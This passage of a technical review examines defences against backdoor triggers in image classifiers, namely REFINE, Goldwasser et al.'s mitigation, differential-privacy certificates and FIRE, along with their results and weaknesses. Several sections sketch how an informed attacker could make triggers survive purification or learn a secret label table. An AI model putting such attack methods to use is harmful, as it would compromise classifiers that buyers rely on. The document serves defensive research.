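The method needs a lot of computation, with 10,000 networks trained for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The limit on CIFAR-10 was only 0.5 for each norm, which allows a uniform change of about 2.3 grey levels and is too small to cover the usual patch triggers. BagFlip, an earlier method that the framework reproduces, limits the number of changed values instead of the norm. That suits small patches better, because the brightness of each changed pixel doesn't matter.

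*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* makes it easier to combine different kinds of randomness by using differential privacy, which measures how much one person's data can affect the output of a random procedure. Researchers already have precise tools for adding up these effects across several steps. The paper uses them to combine random training with Gaussian noise at test time, and tests the result on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One of its two training methods limits and randomises the influence of each training picture. The other trains separate networks on separate parts of the data, so that one poisoned picture can affect only one vote.

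All these certificates assume that the defender runs the training, so they cover an attacker who only poisons the data but not a supplier who hands over a finished classifier. Adding noise at test time limits a supplier's triggers, but it can't guarantee that the labels were right to begin with.

### REFINE: changing the labels along with the picture

A purifier has to preserve the features that distinguish classes only because the classifier's labels keep their meaning. REFINE, a defence by Chen, Shao and colleagues, removes that requirement by using a network to redraw the image and a secret lookup table to change what the labels mean.

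In one example, the table translates the classifier's "airplane" into "cat", so the redrawing network must turn every cat into something the classifier calls an airplane. To train the network, the defender first records the labels that the suspect classifier gives to unlabelled clean pictures. The network learns to redraw those pictures so that the classifier's new labels, once translated, match the recorded ones. Another loss term groups redrawn pictures of the same class together. A person would not recognise a cat in the redrawn cat pictures.

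Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, REFINE reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 0.78% and 1.73%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 points. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, ASR was at most 2.71%. Training REFINE's network took about 37 minutes on one GPU, and the trained network processed 10,000 images in about 6 seconds.

However, the low ASR is partly a result of the table, which translates every class to a different one. If a trigger survived the redrawing and made the classifier return the attacker's class, the table would change that answer to another class, and ASR would record a failure for the attacker even though the picture still had the wrong label. Chen, Shao and colleagues don't report poisoned accuracy, which would show whether this happened. For BadNets, they do show that redrawn clean and triggered pictures look alike and have overlapping features, which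 suggests that the network removed that trigger.

### Does REFINE's theorem prove a trade-off?

Chen, Shao and colleagues base their claim of an unavoidable trade-off on the bound 2*α*√*K*·*W*₁(*μ*, *μ̃*), which is false as stated.

If a purifier replaces each picture with another drawn at random from the same dataset, the overall distribution of features stays the same, so *W*₁ is 0. *α* is 1 because the new picture doesn't depend on the old one. The bound would then require every prediction to stay the same, but with ten equally common classes, about 90% of the labels would change.

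The proof is wrong because the classes where two predictions differ most vary from one pair of pictures to the next, and one step treats them as fixed. However, if *f* gives the scores that the network converts into class probabilities, the average change in those probabilities can't exceed the average distance that each picture's scores move. So the earlier caution about gentle purifiers still stands.

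Even a correct bound would not prove a trade-off, because it covers clean and triggered pictures separately. The REFINE paper's own results also show that the conflict isn't universal. Without the lookup table, REFINE held PhysicalBA to an ASR of 1.60%, with a clean accuracy of 92.86% against 93.59% undefended. For the other six attacks, ASR without the table was between 63% and 99.5%, so the conflict is common in practice. The distance between *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ is a better indicator of the conflict than the bound, because it compares clean and triggered pictures directly.

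### REFINE against an informed attacker

Chen, Shao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how REFINE works but not which table the defender would choose. The attacker fine-tuned the backdoored classifier together with a simulated redrawing network and a random table, hoping the real defence would have little left to change. On CIFAR-10, the attack's ASR against REFINE was 0.98%. The attack also lowered the classifier's own clean accuracy from 91.74% to 84.53%, which a buyer might notice.

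This is a fairly weak test because the extra term in the attacker's loss makes REFINE's clean-picture training easy but doesn't train the classifier to recognise triggers after redrawing. A stronger attacker would simulate many redrawing networks, pass triggered pictures through them and train on the results, as Shi and colleagues' attacker did with ZIP.

Such an attacker would also have to deal with the label table. For ten classes there are 1,334,961 tables in which no class keeps its own label, but the attacker needs to know only which of nine possible answers translates to the desired one. A supplier could plant a trigger for each of the nine and try them in turn. Whether any would survive the redrawing is an open question. Chen, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that REFINE has no theoretical guarantee and that a better adaptive attack might get past it.

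The defence also depends on enough clean images. With only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, clean accuracy fell to 78–80%, although ASR stayed below 3%. Images of the same classes from another dataset worked nearly as well as the originals, with a clean accuracy of 88.39%.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues prove security against any supplier, under strong assumptions about the task. Earlier work showed that a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, unless the tester can break standard encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

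The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 45, a user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80, which is 17, and 45 − 80, which is 65. The user then asks for 17 + 65, which is 82, the right answer. Each of the three answers has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

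This works because the answer for one input follows from the answers for others. A defender can use the same method on a classifier if the true labels follow a known rule. Goldwasser and colleagues do this in two ways, which they call global and local mitigation.

A global mitigator produces a new clean model. One version applies when each input is a string of *n* values of +1 or −1, all strings are equally likely, and the true label is close to a weighted sum of products of input values. Each product in the sum must have a weight of at least *τ* in absolute value. Labels given by shallow decision trees are one example. The defender queries the suspect model to find which products matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data.

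The supplier can't influence the result, because any accurate model leads to the same list. The method requires the model's average squared error to be at most (*τ*/6)². An error that small can shift each weight by at most *τ*/3, so products that matter keep a weight of at least 2*τ*/3 and the others stay at *τ*/3 or below. The defender keeps the products with weights above *τ*/2. Apart from a negligible chance of failure, the new model depends only on the fresh data.

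A local mitigator corrects the answer for one input *x*\*. If the true answer is a linear function of the input, the defender can draw two random points that lie on a line with *x*\*, query the model at both, and extrapolate the answers to *x*\*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point is individually distributed like an ordinary input, so the supplier can't have corrupted the answers at many of them without ruining the model's accuracy. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it queries points close to *x*\*, where the supplier would have made changes.

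Extending the line magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within *δ* for inputs with *n* numbers, the model has to be accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*) on most inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture, *n* is 3,072, so the model's error on most inputs would have to be about 61,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy when the noise in the true labels is harmless. They also extend the method to polynomials, where the loss grows quickly with the degree.

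Image labels don't fit these assumptions. Random points in the space of all possible pictures look like static and have no true label, and an image halfway between a photo of a horse and a photo of a ship is neither a horse nor a ship. Image labels clearly have some regularity, or networks couldn't learn them, but no known formula lets a defender derive one picture's label from the labels of others.

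Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some such structure is necessary. If the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model on an input reveals only that input's label. The defender could learn as much from ordinary labelled examples, so the suspect model saves no effort over training a new one. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real models.

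### Secret randomness

Without a known rule for the labels, a defender can still try to keep something secret from the attacker, most simply fresh noise. The Gaussian limit depends on that noise being fresh. If the defender's software always started from the same random seed, a supplier who knew the seed could build a classifier that subtracted the noise.

Choosing secretly among several purifiers is less reliable. If a defender picks at random between ZIP with blur and ZIP with greyscale, a supplied classifier can tell which was used by whether the picture is grey, and apply the matching test. The distance between clean and triggered pictures is then the average of the distances under the two purifiers, so the defender would do better to always use the purifier with the smaller distance.

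The defender's secret choice helps when the purified picture doesn't reveal it. As an extreme case, suppose clean pictures come out of purification dark and triggered ones light, so that the distance between them is 1. If the defender tosses a coin for each picture and inverts the picture on heads, clean and triggered pictures are both light half the time, and the distance falls to 0.

The classifier also loses any information that brightness carried about the class, so the defender needs a way to undo the choice afterwards. REFINE does something similar by scrambling the classifier's input and using a table to unscramble its output. But REFINE uses the same table for every picture, and changing it requires new training. An attacker who can submit a few triggered pictures and see the labels may learn the table's entry for the backdoor's target class.

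### Repairing the model from inside

A defender who can access the network's internal features can change how the classifier behaves, so the supplier no longer controls the function that produces the label. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, FIRE, that does this without altering the picture or the weights. FIRE assumes that a trigger shifts the internal features of every picture in roughly the same direction, and subtracts that shift as each picture passes through the network.

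FIRE estimates the direction in two ways and averages the results. The first compares the average features of triggered pictures with those of 100 clean ones. The second compares each triggered picture with a blurred, colour-shifted copy of itself, on the assumption that these changes damage the trigger more than the object. FIRE then tries the correction at several depths of the network, starting with the earliest, and returns the first label that differs from the original prediction.

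Ahlers and colleagues first tested how well such a correction could work by calculating the direction from 100 pictures with and without a known trigger. In a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, correcting at the best depth restored 91.66% of triggered pictures to their true label, compared with a clean accuracy of 91.84%. The correction worked early in the network for Blended but only in the middle for WaNet.

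In the realistic test, FIRE had to estimate the direction from triggered pictures as they arrived. The table shows the share of pictures that the smaller of two networks labeled correctly on CIFAR-10, and the time per picture.

| Attack | ZIP | FIRE, first triggered picture | FIRE, tenth triggered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 27.19% | 22.56% | 86.22% |
| Blended | 45.00% | 25.44% | 64.00% |
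| WaNet | 33.63% | 17.56% | 71.44% |
| Time | 1.4 seconds | 12–17 milliseconds | 12–17 milliseconds |

By the tenth image, FIRE outperformed ZIP in all 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. Simpler methods sometimes outperformed FIRE. Against FTrojan on GTSRB, ShrinkPad restored 91.73% of triggered images, while FIRE restored 76.37%.

FIRE only works on inputs that a detector has already flagged as triggered, so a trigger that gets past the detector also gets past FIRE. When a fifth of the flagged pictures were clean, the average share of triggered pictures restored at the tenth position fell only from 72.78% to 68.52%. The wrongly flagged pictures may be harmed more. FIRE returns the first label that differs from the original, so if it changes the label of a correctly classified clean picture, the new label is wrong. Ahlers and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

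They also don't report a test against an attacker who knows the defence. The attacker controls training in their threat model, and could therefore train the network to make the trigger shift the features of different pictures in different directions. Results for the InputAware attack, which gives each picture its own trigger, suggest this could work. With the direction calculated from known pairs, it left the largest gap of all, with 84.10% of triggered GTSRB signs restored against a clean accuracy of 97.51%. Training under transformations could also weaken the comparison with blurred copies, because the trigger would then survive the blur along with the object.
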